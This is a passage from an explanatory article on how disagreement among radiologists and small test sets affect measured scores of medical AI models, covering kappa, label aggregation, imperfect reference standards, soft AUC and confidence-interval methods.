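Published studies often plan for less than a precise estimate of kappa. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans for infected hip and knee replacements, calculated that it needed 59 cases for a 90% chance of ruling out a kappa of 0.50. A small sample can do that if the true kappa is much higher, but the calculation was not designed to establish the true value. Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First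 post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, planned for precision instead, calculating that 250 breasts from 125 women, 22% of them with cancer, would put the lower limit of the confidence interval within 0.07 of kappa if each group had at least six readers.

These intervals can still be too narrow. Kowalska and colleagues warn that counting both eyes of one animal as independent cases exaggerates precision, and the same applies to both breasts or several lesions in one patient. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a widely used formula for Fleiss' kappa, built into packages including SPSS, is invalid for confidence intervals. Geijer and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly resample the cases and recalculate kappa. However, resampling only the cases doesn't show how much kappa would change with different radiologists.

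Many papers describe kappa with a word instead of giving the number. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch, who labelled kappa "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. The dog examiners' 0.18 is "slight" on this scale but "poor" on two others. The interval for the rare finding, 0.12 to 0.77, runs from "slight" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

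No study has established that a "substantial" kappa is good enough for a test set, and Geijer and colleagues point out that whether a given value is sufficient may depend on the setting. Vach and Gerke add that labels such as "substantial" should never be applied to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa for the same reads.

### Agreement on chest X-rays

In *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025) had six clinicians label 100 X-rays for findings outside the lungs, such as fractures, an enlarged heart or medical devices. All six had trained in radiology, with experience ranging from a year or two to more than ten years. The main result was a kappa of 0.87 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.93), which the team describes as almost perfect agreement.

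This was a free-marginal kappa, which bases chance agreement on the number of possible answers, not how often readers choose each one. With yes/no labels it behaves like PABAK and stays high when findings are rare. Negative agreement was 0.97 (0.95 to 0.98), but positive agreement was only 0.25 (0.18 to 0.54). When one clinician marked a finding, another marked it about one time in four. Pehrson and colleagues conclude that the annotations are consistent and reliable, which is fair for the absence of a finding, but the positive cases in a test set built from these labels would be very unreliable. The team had chosen the X-rays mainly for lung findings, so many labels had few positives to agree on.

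When the clinicians relabelled the same X-rays at least three weeks later, their agreement with their own earlier reads, measured by PABAK, was 0.94 (0.93 to 0.95). In raw terms, they contradicted themselves on about 3% of yes/no answers and one another on about 6.5%. A fair part of the disagreement between colleagues may therefore be inconsistency that each would show alone. Like the headline figure, the 0.94 mostly reflects findings left unmarked, in this case by the same clinician both times.

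Wei and colleagues measured how consistently chest radiologists decided whether to accept all the AI-suggested labels for a case in REVEAL-CXR, the RSNA benchmark. They report a kappa of 0.62 (0.59 to 0.65) over 1,000 X-rays with three readers each, which suggests moderate agreement. This probably overstates how far the radiologists agreed with each other, because each radiologist was compared with the majority of the three, which included that radiologist's own vote.

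Comparing each radiologist with a majority that includes their own vote raises kappa a lot. If three people answered by tossing coins, each would differ from the majority only when the other two agreed on the opposite answer, which happens one time in four. Raw agreement with the majority would be 75% and chance agreement 50%, giving a kappa of 0.50 for random answers. By the same arithmetic, a kappa of 0.62 against the majority corresponds to only about 0.25 between two of the radiologists. The increase is smaller for rare findings, so the gap between the kappas for airspace opacity (0.48) and hiatal hernia (0.81) would probably be even wider if radiologists were compared in pairs.

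### Mammograms and AI-written text

Radiologists who read screening mammograms decide whether to call each woman back for more tests. Onega, Anderson and colleagues (2013) gave three expert radiologists 314 mammograms, 143 of them from women with cancer. On average, pairs of experts agreed on whether to recall the woman in 74.3% of the cancer cases and 62.6% of the others, compared with the 50% expected if they had decided by tossing coins.

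At least two of the three readers agreed on both recall and the location of the lesion in more than 90% of cases. With three readers and a yes/no question, two must always agree on whether to recall, so only disagreement about location could lower this figure. All three agreed on 55.2% of cancer cases (approximate 95% interval 47% to 63%) and 42.1% of cases without cancer (35% to 50%). Onega and colleagues conclude that a test set needs at least three independent experts and then a consensus between them, especially for cases without cancer.

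Radiologists can disagree even more when they rate AI-written text. In *MedTutor* (Jang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026), radiologists rated teaching material that language models had written from radiology reports, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team merged the five grades into three and measured agreement between two board-certified radiologists on 50 cases per task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 for one model's textbook summaries, 0.49 for the relevance of the research papers the system found, and 0.05 for the quality of multiple-choice questions.

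Jang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and with 50 cases the difference between 0.66 and 0.49 could easily be sampling error. The agreement of 0.05 is harder to dismiss, because two radiologists whose ratings match barely better than chance are not measuring the same quality. The average of their scores is therefore weak evidence of whether the questions were good.

### Why radiologists disagree

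Sometimes one radiologist misses what another sees. Wu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *GazeXPErT*, tracked the eyes of 13 readers looking for tumours on 346 PET/CT scans, which combine CT with a map of how much sugar the tissues consume. They describe three kinds of error: never looking at the right spot, looking at it without recognising anything, and recognising something but judging it wrongly. Because even experts can look straight at a target without perceiving it, the team recorded a lesion only when the reader selected it and confirmed the choice with a keystroke. Misses of this kind are partly a matter of luck, so a reader may well catch the finding on another day. They contribute to disagreement between one reader's repeated reads as well as between different readers.

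Two radiologists can also see the same thing but need different amounts of evidence to call it positive. Of the 149 patients in the multiple sclerosis example, one neurologist judged 84 to be certain cases and the other 44. When readers' thresholds differ, the same reader tends to be the stricter one each time they disagree. Among the dogs, one examiner was stricter in six of the seven disagreements, although with so few cases this could be chance (p = 0.059). Because a reader's threshold can stay the same from month to month, high agreement with their own earlier readings but low agreement with colleagues suggests that readers differ in their thresholds or in what they think the question means.

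Vague definitions are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. Jang and colleagues attribute the agreement score of 0.05 for multiple-choice questions to rating criteria that needed more detail. Wei and colleagues had to merge the answers "Agree Mostly" and "Disagree" because the REVEAL-CXR radiologists didn't distinguish between them consistently. Geijer and colleagues note that readers can perceive an image identically but grade it differently because they interpret the steps of the scale differently. A trial round on a few cases would probably expose these problems before the radiologists had put in much time.

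Other disagreements would remain even if readers were fully attentive and had perfect instructions, because the image doesn't contain enough information to settle them. Wu and colleagues let readers mark a lesion as "certain" or "uncertain", since many small lymph nodes that light up on a scan could be either cancer or a reaction to something harmless, and only follow-up or further clinical information can show which. Similarly, a harmless lump on a mammogram may need more imaging before anyone can be confident that it is harmless, which might be part of the reason Onega's experts agreed less on the women without cancer.

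## What does disagreement do to a model's measured score?

Label errors can greatly change a model's measured score. An AI model that truly finds 95% of collapsed lungs can have a measured sensitivity of 65% or 100% against the same radiologist's labels, depending on whether the model and the radiologist make the same mistakes.

### Turning several reads into one answer

Majority voting is the simplest rule, but it discards how close the vote was. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, object that an image that six of ten experts call positive gets the same label as one that all ten call positive. With an even number of readers, researchers also need a rule for ties. In *Ran Score* (2026), six radiologists labelled written X-ray reports, and a label required four votes. The team had no adjudicator and excluded uncertain cases,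 so the test left out some of the hardest reports.

When an adjudicator settles a disagreement, the final label no longer shows that the readers disagreed, and a different adjudicator might have decided the other way. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) that researchers should treat the adjudicator's answer as one more expert's opinion. Adjudication also can't correct a mistake that both original readers made, because only disagreements go to the adjudicator.

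In a consensus discussion, the readers look at the image together until they settle on an answer. This can preserve a faint finding that only one of them noticed, but it can also let a senior or confident colleague sway the rest. Unless the team saved the original reads, nobody can tell afterwards how far the readers had disagreed.

The rule for settling disagreements sometimes makes almost no difference to a model's score. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compares a third pathologist's vote with a consensus between the original pathologists as ways of settling disputes about which cells in dog tumours were dividing. The totals differed by 30 cells, or 0.22%. An AI model trained and tested on each version scored 0.791 and 0.790 on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of the model's flags that are right.

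Other methods give more weight to readers who seem more reliable. The best known comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. It doesn't need to know the right answers in advance. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips, lists the steps:

1. Estimate the most likely answer for each case from all the readers' labels.
2. Use those answers to estimate each reader's error rates.
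3. Work out the most likely answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met.

Suppose the method estimates that a fifth of patients have a collapsed lung, that radiologist A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and that B and C each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. A reports a collapsed lung, and B and C don't. If the lung has collapsed, the chance of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.152. If it hasn't, the chance is 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.016. After allowing for prevalence, the probability of a collapsed lung is 70%, so the method labels the lung as collapsed, whereas a majority vote would not.

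STAPLE, a method from 2004, does the same for outlines by estimating the probability that each pixel belongs to the structure. Both methods produce probabilities, but researchers who need a single answer usually round them to yes or no, which discards the remaining uncertainty.

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that readers make their mistakes independently. If B and C trained together and overlook the same faint lines, the method treats their agreement as evidence of reliability and counts A's correct answers as false alarms. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found this kind of error in simulations of tests for an infection. When the blood tests' errors were correlated but the statistical model treated them as independent, the model underestimated the specificity of another test, laboratory culture. This bias grew as the correlation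 increased.

Three radiologists' answers to a yes/no question don't provide enough data to check whether their errors were independent. The answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and estimating the prevalence and two error rates per reader requires all seven.

These methods seem to be rare in practice, at least for text. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed text datasets and found that 34% used majority voting and only two publications used Dawid and Skene's method. For 46% of the datasets, the creators didn't clearly report how they settled disagreements.

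### Scores against an imperfect reference

Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 patients have a collapsed lung, a prevalence of 10%. One radiologist, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, supplies the reference standard. The AI model being tested has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

The radiologist recognises 1,800 of the collapsed lungs and wrongly marks 900 of the 18,000 other patients as positive. The reference standard therefore has 2,700 positive cases, and a third of them are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the radiologist's, it flags 95% of the 1,800 real cases (1,710) and 5% of the 900 false ones (45). Its apparent sensitivity is 1,755 out of 2,700, or 65%.

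A perfect model would flag only the 1,800 real cases and score 67%, so this reference standard can barely distinguish a perfect model from a good one.

The size of the distortion depends on prevalence. If half the patients had a collapsed lung, the same model and radiologist would produce an apparent sensitivity of 90%, because the radiologist's false alarms would make up a much smaller share of the reference positives. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence when the reference standard is imperfect, although they normally do not. A test set enriched with positive cases can therefore give a different sensitivity from an ordinary one, even if its positive cases are no easier.

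Shared errors push the score up. The model in the example also raises 900 false alarms. If they all fall on the same patients as the radiologist's 900, they all count as correct:

| Model under test | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitive and specific, independent errors | 65% | 94.0% |
| Same, but repeats half of the radiologist's false alarms | 80% | 96.3% |
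| Same, but shares as many errors as possible | 100% | 99.4% |
| Perfect model | 67% | 98.8% |

The first three rows have the same true sensitivity and specificity. The model that repeats the radiologist's mistakes scores higher than the perfect model on both measures.

A moderate overlap between a model's errors and those of the reference standard is enough to inflate the model's score. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test detects only half of the infected patients. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' results are independent among infected patients, but 96% if their correlation is 0.4.

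One reason AI models and experts make the same mistakes is that some images are misleading or unclear to both. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* collected photographs of skin lesions that AI models consistently misclassified and showed them to dermatologists. The dermatologists' agreement with the images' labels had a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.61 on a control set.

Models can also learn the habits of whoever labelled their training data. Fytas and colleagues scored the same chest X-ray models against labels from written reports and against labels from radiologists who saw only the images. Switching labels changed both the models' scores and their ranking, and for some findings the best model under one set of labels failed under the other. Many of the models had trained on labels that software extracted from reports. A high score against report labels might therefore partly reflect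 conventions about what doctors write down, which the training and test labels share.

Researchers who know the radiologist's error rates can calculate a model's true score from its measured one. In the first row of the table, this recovers the true sensitivity of 95%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes a related correction that uses kappa to estimate how unreliable the experts are.

Such corrections can fail badly when the model and the radiologist tend to make the same errors. For the second row, the same arithmetic gives a sensitivity of 119%, which is impossible and so shows that something is wrong. A slight overlap in errors would be harder to spot. If the model repeated 10% of the radiologist's false alarms instead of the 5% expected by chance, the corrected sensitivity would be a believable 98%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found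 that all the correction methods it tried performed poorly in simulations with linked errors.

### The coin-toss model

Elangovan and colleagues estimate how well a competent radiologist would score against a majority label. They treat the share of experts who chose that label for a case as the probability that another expert would choose it too. If three of five experts chose the label, another expert's expected accuracy on that case is 60%.

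If 60% of experts support the label on each of 100 cases, an expert's chance of scoring at least 80% is about 1 in 60,000. If 90% support it, the chance is 99%. When support is close to 50%, an expert does no better than random guessing.

Expected F1 also depends on prevalence. For a support share of *p* and a prevalence of *m*, expected F1 is 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*). With a support share of 90%, it is 0.90 if half the cases are positive and 0.64 if a tenth are.

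The team tested these predictions on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. Five radiologists had supplied the reference labels, and three others had read the same X-rays. Averaged over nine findings, those three had an accuracy of 95% when the reference panel was unanimous and 63% when it split three to two, close to the predicted values of nearly 100% and 60%. The team also tested four AI models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5.1's accuracy was similar to Gemini 3's on the three findings below:

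| Finding and panel vote | Cases | Positive | Accuracy: radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | F1: radiologists | F1: Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, 3–2 | 142 | 72 | 66% | 63% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart, 5–0 | 162 | 6 | 98% | 91% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Enlarged heart, all | 500 | 151 | 81% | 75% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Lung opacity, 3–2 | 106 | 55 | 62% | 59% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Lung opacity, 5–0 | 269 | 142 | 96% | 89% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
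| Lung opacity, all | 500 | 264 | 86% | 81% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Medical devices, 3–2 | 50 | 29 | 67% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Medical devices, 5–0 | 345 | 158 | 98% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Medical devices, all | 500 | 261 | 93% | 72% | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Over all 500 X-rays, Gemini 3 looked almost as good as the radiologists at recognising an enlarged heart, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.68. On the X-rays where the panel was unanimous, Gemini 3's F1 was only half the radiologists'. Disputed cases can also reverse a comparison between two AI models. On average, the older Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on cases where the panel split three to two, and worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement whenever even experts score poorly overall.

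The theory's weakness is that five votes give only a rough idea of how all radiologists would answer. If five radiologists answered by tossing fair coins, the majority would contain 69% of the votes on average, but a sixth radiologist doing the same would match the majority only half the time.

Elangovan and colleagues also go too far when they say that a 60% share limits machines to the same expected accuracy as people. Suppose 60% of radiologists would call a certain type of case positive. A panel of five would have a positive majority 68% of the time, and another radiologist would match the panel 54% of the time. A model that always called such cases positive would match the panel 68% of the time, so it would score higher than the radiologist just by being consistent.

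### Does it help to separate cases by agreement?

The gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists on medical devices is convincing. On the 345 X-rays where the panel was unanimous, 158 of them positive, Gemini 3's accuracy was 72%. The margin of error is about five percentage points, far less than the 26-point gap. On the 50 disputed cases the margin is about 13 points, so Gemini 3's slightly higher F1 there means very little.

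The halved F1 for enlarged hearts is much less reliable because only six of the 162 unanimous cases were positive. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms. If it had found one more, its F1 would have been 0.42 instead of 0.35. Its sensitivity, four out of six, has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 96%.

The negative cases provide better evidence. Gemini 3 wrongly reported an enlarged heart in 13 of 156 patients, while the radiologists averaged only about three errors of any kind over all 162 cases, so it probably does raise more false alarms than they do. It is impossible to tell whether it misses more enlarged hearts that every expert can see.

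For pneumonia, the panel was unanimous on 394 X-rays, and only two of those were positive. A 100-case set with the same mix as the enlarged-heart data would have about 32 unanimous cases, one of them positive. Separating cases by agreement makes sense for common findings, but in a small set it often leaves too few positives to measure sensitivity.

Results from dermatology partly support the theory. Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, counted an answer as correct if the right skin condition was among the top three suggestions. In one dataset, dermatologists scored 92% and the AI 82% where a panel of three was unanimous, but 62% and 63% where all three panel members disagreed. In another dataset, the dermatologists' lead shrank from 23 percentage points to 11. Disagreement can therefore hide part of a real difference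 in skill.

Elangovan and colleagues also analyzed about 200,000 mammograms, but had no independent radiologist to compare with the AI. They simulated one by drawing from the same reads that formed the reference standard, which guaranteed that the simulated radiologist would be 100% accurate wherever the original readers agreed.

### Using the votes as the label

Researchers can also skip the merging step. Lionetti and colleagues use the share of positive votes as the label, so a case that two of three radiologists call positive counts as two-thirds positive and one-third negative.

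For every pair of cases, their soft AUC multiplies the share of positive votes for the case the model scores higher by the share of negative votes for the other. It then adds up these products and divides by the total of all positive shares times the total of all negative shares. When the votes on every case are unanimous, this gives the ordinary AUC.

Suppose three radiologists read four X-rays, and the numbers who see a collapsed lung are three, two, one and none. A model can rank the X-rays in different orders:

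| Votes, from the model's highest score to its lowest | Ordinary AUC | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 3, 1, 2, 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The second and third orders each swap two X-rays that differ by one vote. Ordinary AUC stays the same when the X-rays with three and two votes are swapped, because both have a positive majority, but it falls by 0.25 when those with two votes and one vote are swapped. Soft AUC falls by the same amount for both swaps. Its highest possible value here is 0.86, so a soft AUC can't be compared with an ordinary one.

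Lionetti and colleagues compared four older image-recognition networks on ten chest X-ray tasks and three skin-lesion tasks. Switching to soft AUC changed which network ranked first in four of the 13 tasks: collapsed lung in the Vietnamese VinDr collection, enlarged heart and atelectasis (a partly airless lung) in CheXpert, and skin-lesion colour. The change was clearest for collapsed lung, where EfficientNet dropped from first to third as its score fell from 0.958 to 0.903. VGG-16 ranked first instead, with a score that fell only from 0.928 to 0.924.

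Other changes were too small to matter. Among ten entries from a CheXpert leaderboard, the one that was best at detecting an enlarged heart dropped to sixth under soft AUC, only 0.004 behind the new leader. With roughly 150 positive cases, a single X-ray can change an ordinary AUC by up to 0.007.

The team also resampled the radiologists' votes to see how often different votes would change the rankings. Soft AUC gave significantly more stable rankings than ordinary AUC in three of nine tasks. The soft version of average precision, a score that puts more weight on the model's most confident positive calls, did so in eight of nine. Because the team resampled votes and not patients, these results don't show whether the rankings would hold on new cases.

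A soft label is only an estimate. If two of three radiologists call a case positive, the share of all radiologists who would agree could plausibly be from 9% to 99%, but soft AUC treats it as exactly 67%.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) takes this extra uncertainty into account. The study tested AI models that choose among 419 skin conditions. Dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses for each case in order of likelihood. The usual scoring method gives a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice 1/2 and so on, then treats the diagnosis with the highest total as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead generated many plausible sets of weights from the same lists and scored the models against all of them.

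For one photograph, six dermatologists were divided mainly between haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One AI model's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma. They contained the top diagnosis in 70% of the simulated results under one statistical method and 52% under another. The suggestions of a model that listed both conditions contained it in at least 99%.

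At least a quarter of the dermatology cases had significant uncertainty about the top diagnosis. A model's overall accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible labels were correct, and the usual scoring typically overestimated it. The size of the overestimate depends on how much the method is set to trust the dermatologists. The team tried several settings because it had no good way to measure how much trust was warranted. The method is therefore better at showing that a score is sensitive to the choice of labels than at finding the true score.

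### Keeping only the cases on which experts agree

Many teams avoid uncertain labels by removing disputed cases. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of how AI explanations affect doctors, used 80 of 160 labelled cases and excluded any that one annotator had marked "Not present" and another "Definitely present". Pairwise kappa among the three annotators was then 0.45 to 0.50 if "Maybe present" counted as positive. Kappa was perfect if the "maybe" votes were ignored, but only because the selection had removed every direct contradiction. REVEAL-CXR kept only cases on which most readers agreed.

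For enlarged hearts, restricting the test to unanimous cases would raise the radiologists' accuracy from 81% to 98% and Gemini 3's from 75% to 91%. It would also remove 145 of the 151 positive cases, probably because heart size is a matter of degree and the panel agreed more easily on normal hearts than on slightly large ones. A program that never reported an enlarged heart would be 96% accurate on the remaining cases, better than Gemini 3.

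Radiology researchers call this kind of distortion spectrum bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, an estimate from a narrow range of patients is valid for those patients but may not apply to others. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that developers' datasets may contain too much obvious disease, which can inflate reported performance. The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of offensive language, text classifiers' scores dropped sharply as agreement among annotators fell.

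Filtering out disagreement can also make a model look worse. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) tested tools for finding factual errors in medical text. A language model seemed "unworkably prone to false alarms" when it was scored against a reference limited to passages on which all annotators agreed. Its measured precision changed substantially after reviewers adjudicated the disputed passages, because they could confirm real errors that only one annotator or the language model had noticed.

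The argument for filtering out disputed cases is that only agreed cases have a defensible answer. If 60% of radiologists would call a case positive, a majority of a five-person panel would still call it negative about a third of the time, and it would be unfair to mark a model wrong because of who happened to be on the panel. Missing something that all five experts saw is much more serious, so the argument is a good one when the aim is to find clear mistakes.

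A model's score on only the cases where radiologists agreed doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary patients, many of whom have ambiguous images. Agreement among a small panel is also weaker evidence that a case is clear than it seems. Three radiologists picked at random would be unanimous on 28% of cases that divide the profession 60–40.

Disputed cases are therefore worth keeping, even if they need a different kind of score. A CT scan or a later X-ray can settle some of them. For the rest, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a system should be appropriately uncertain when the evidence is ambiguous. If a panel votes three to two that a heart is enlarged, a model that puts the chance at 55% does better by that standard than one that puts it at 99%, even though both agree with the majority.

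## How precise is a score from 50, 100 or 500 cases?

Even with perfect labels, sampling error can shift a score by several percentage points. A program that correctly classifies 80% of all patients could easily score 75% on one set of 100 cases and 85% on another.

### The standard error of a proportion

Score each case 1 if the program is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that accuracy is the average of these scores. If the program is right about a share *p* of all patients, the variance of a single score is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent cases divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error:

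standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

With *p* = 0.80 and 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.16 / 100), or four percentage points. About 95% of such test sets would give a score within 1.96 standard errors, or roughly eight points, of the true value.

| Cases | Standard error at 80% | 95% interval for a score of 80% | 95% interval for a score of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 67% to 89% | 85% to 98% |
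| 100 | 4.0 points | 71% to 87% | 89% to 98% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 76% to 83% | 93% to 97% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 78% to 82% | 94% to 96% |

These are Wilson intervals, explained below. (Fifty cases can't give a score of exactly 95%, so that entry is the formula's value for 47.5 correct answers.)

A program that scores 80% on 50 cases might be wrong about anywhere from one patient in nine to one in three. The intervals for a score of 95% are narrower, but still wide relative to the error rate. On 100 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anything from 2% to 11%.

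Test sets of this size are normal. André and colleagues cite a survey of papers on outlining from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a major meeting on medical image computing. The median test set in the survey had 62 cases, and a quarter had 25 or fewer.

### Sensitivity depends only on the positives

The first section's made-up test set had 100 X-rays, 20 of them with a collapsed lung. The program was right about 88 of the 100, so the interval for its accuracy runs from 80% to 93%. It correctly identified 72 of the 80 healthy cases, which gives an interval for specificity of 81% to 95%. It found 16 of the 20 collapsed lungs, and the interval for sensitivity is wider, from 58% to 92%, because only those 20 cases can show how often the program misses disease.

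For rarer findings, the interval covers most plausible values of sensitivity. If a program finds 9 of 10 positive cases, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with an interval from about 60% to 98%.

AUC is calculated from both positive and negative cases, but the smaller group limits its precision. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest variance an AUC can have as AUC × (1 − AUC) divided by the number of cases in the smaller group. With 10 positive cases and an AUC of 0.90, the standard error could be as large as 0.095, and adding thousands of negative cases would not lower that limit. For 100 cases and the same AUC, the more common Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.066 with 10 positive cases and 0.032 with 50, so enriching a test set with positive cases can halve the uncertainty without adding any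 reads.

### When the program makes no errors

Suppose a program finds all 20 collapsed lungs in a test set. If it misses a share *q* of all collapsed lungs, its chance of missing none in *n* cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 20 cases, the program could therefore miss about 15% of collapsed lungs (14% by the exact calculation) and still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

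This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is useful in drug safety, where a trial may record no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For evidence that a program misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs, a hospital needs about 300 positive cases with no misses.

The rule gives a one-sided limit. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* has a formula for other confidence levels, and the same reasoning gives a more cautious limit of about 4.6/*n* at 99%. The rule applies only when there are no errors. A single miss in 100 positive cases raises the one-sided limit from 3% to 4.7%.

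### Ways to calculate an interval

The choice of method matters most when there are few cases or few errors:

| Method | 9 of 10 found | 20 of 20 found |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 71% to 109% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 60% to 98% | 84% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 55% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 70% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 59% to 98% | 84% to 100% |

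The **Wald interval** is the textbook method. It uses the measured score to calculate the standard error, then extends 1.96 standard errors either side of that score. For 9 of 10, the standard error is √(0.09 / 10), or 0.095, and the interval extends past 100%. For 20 of 20, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. A program with a true sensitivity of 95% will find every positive case in 36% of test sets with 20 positive cases. The Wald interval excludes the true value in all those sets, so its coverage can't be above 64%.

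**Wilson.** Wilson's method tries out possible true values and keeps those that are compatible with the result. The standard error comes from the value being tried, not from the measured score. If the true sensitivity were 60%, the standard error for 10 cases would be 0.155, and a score of 90% would be 1.94 standard errors away, so 60% just stays in. If it were 55%, the distance would be 2.2 standard errors, so 55% is out. Solving for the two end points gives

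[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is now the measured score and *z* is 1.96. The method can still fail when the true value is very close to 100%. If the true sensitivity is 98.3%, a program tested on 10 positive cases will miss at least one about 16% of the time, and the interval will then end just below the true value. Coverage in that case is 84%.

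The **Clopper–Pearson** method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a standard error. For a score of nine out of ten, the lower limit is the true sensitivity at which a score of nine or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true sensitivity at which a score of nine or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The intervals contain the true sensitivity at least 95% of the time, but usually more, so they are wider than necessary.

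**Percentile bootstrap.** The bootstrap treats the test set as a small copy of the patient population:

1. Draw a case at random, put it back, and repeat until the new set is as large as the original.
2. Calculate the score on the new set.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Sort the scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Bootstrapping works for almost any score, including AUC and average Dice, but the resampled sets can contain only patients from the original set. If the program missed no positive cases in the original set, it misses none in any resampled set, so the interval for sensitivity has zero width, as Wald's does. When the original set has very few positives or very few negatives, some resampled sets may contain none of that kind, which leaves AUC undefined. *meval*, a set of statistical tools for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025),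 avoids this by drawing positive and negative cases separately.

**BCa bootstrap.** The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap uses the same resampled scores but chooses different percentiles. It calculates a bias term, *b*, from the share of resampled scores at or below the original score, and an acceleration term, *a*, from how the score changes when each case is left out in turn. The lower percentile is then

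Φ(*b* + (*b* − 1.96) / (1 − *a*(*b* − 1.96)))

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a percentile. The upper one has +1.96 in place of −1.96. If both terms are zero, the method gives the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. If *b* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.05, it uses roughly the 5th and 99th. The correction helps with skewed scores, but the acceleration term is undefined when leaving out a case never changes the score, as with 20 of 20.

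**Bayesian interval.** A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each true value was before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every sensitivity from 0% to 100% as equally likely, finding 9 of 10 gives a 95% chance that the true value lies between 59% and 98%. People often misread a confidence interval as this kind of probability statement. The result depends on the prior. Including an earlier test in which the program found 45 of 50 would narrow the interval to 80% to 95%, which is reasonable if the earlier patients were similar but misleading if they were easier to diagnose.

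Some published confidence intervals have no width. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025) tested a program for detecting 16 findings on chest and abdominal CT scans. For clinically significant widening of the aorta, they reported an AUC of 1.00 with an interval of 1.00. For significant urinary stones, the interval ran from 0.00 to 1.00. They acknowledged that the perfect scores reflect the small number of significant cases. They calculated the intervals with DeLong's method, the usual choice for AUC. Sutariya and Petersen's tools switch to a different method when the AUC is perfect or the group has 50 cases or fewer, because DeLong's intervals have very poor coverage in those situations.

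### Testing the intervals themselves

To compare the methods, André and colleagues built artificial populations whose true scores they knew. They took the results of 19 AI models on each of 12 outlining tasks, such as tracing brain or liver tumours, and of 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks, with images ranging from eye photographs to X-rays. For each of the 456 combinations of model and task, they smoothed the observed results into a continuous distribution and treated it as the whole population.

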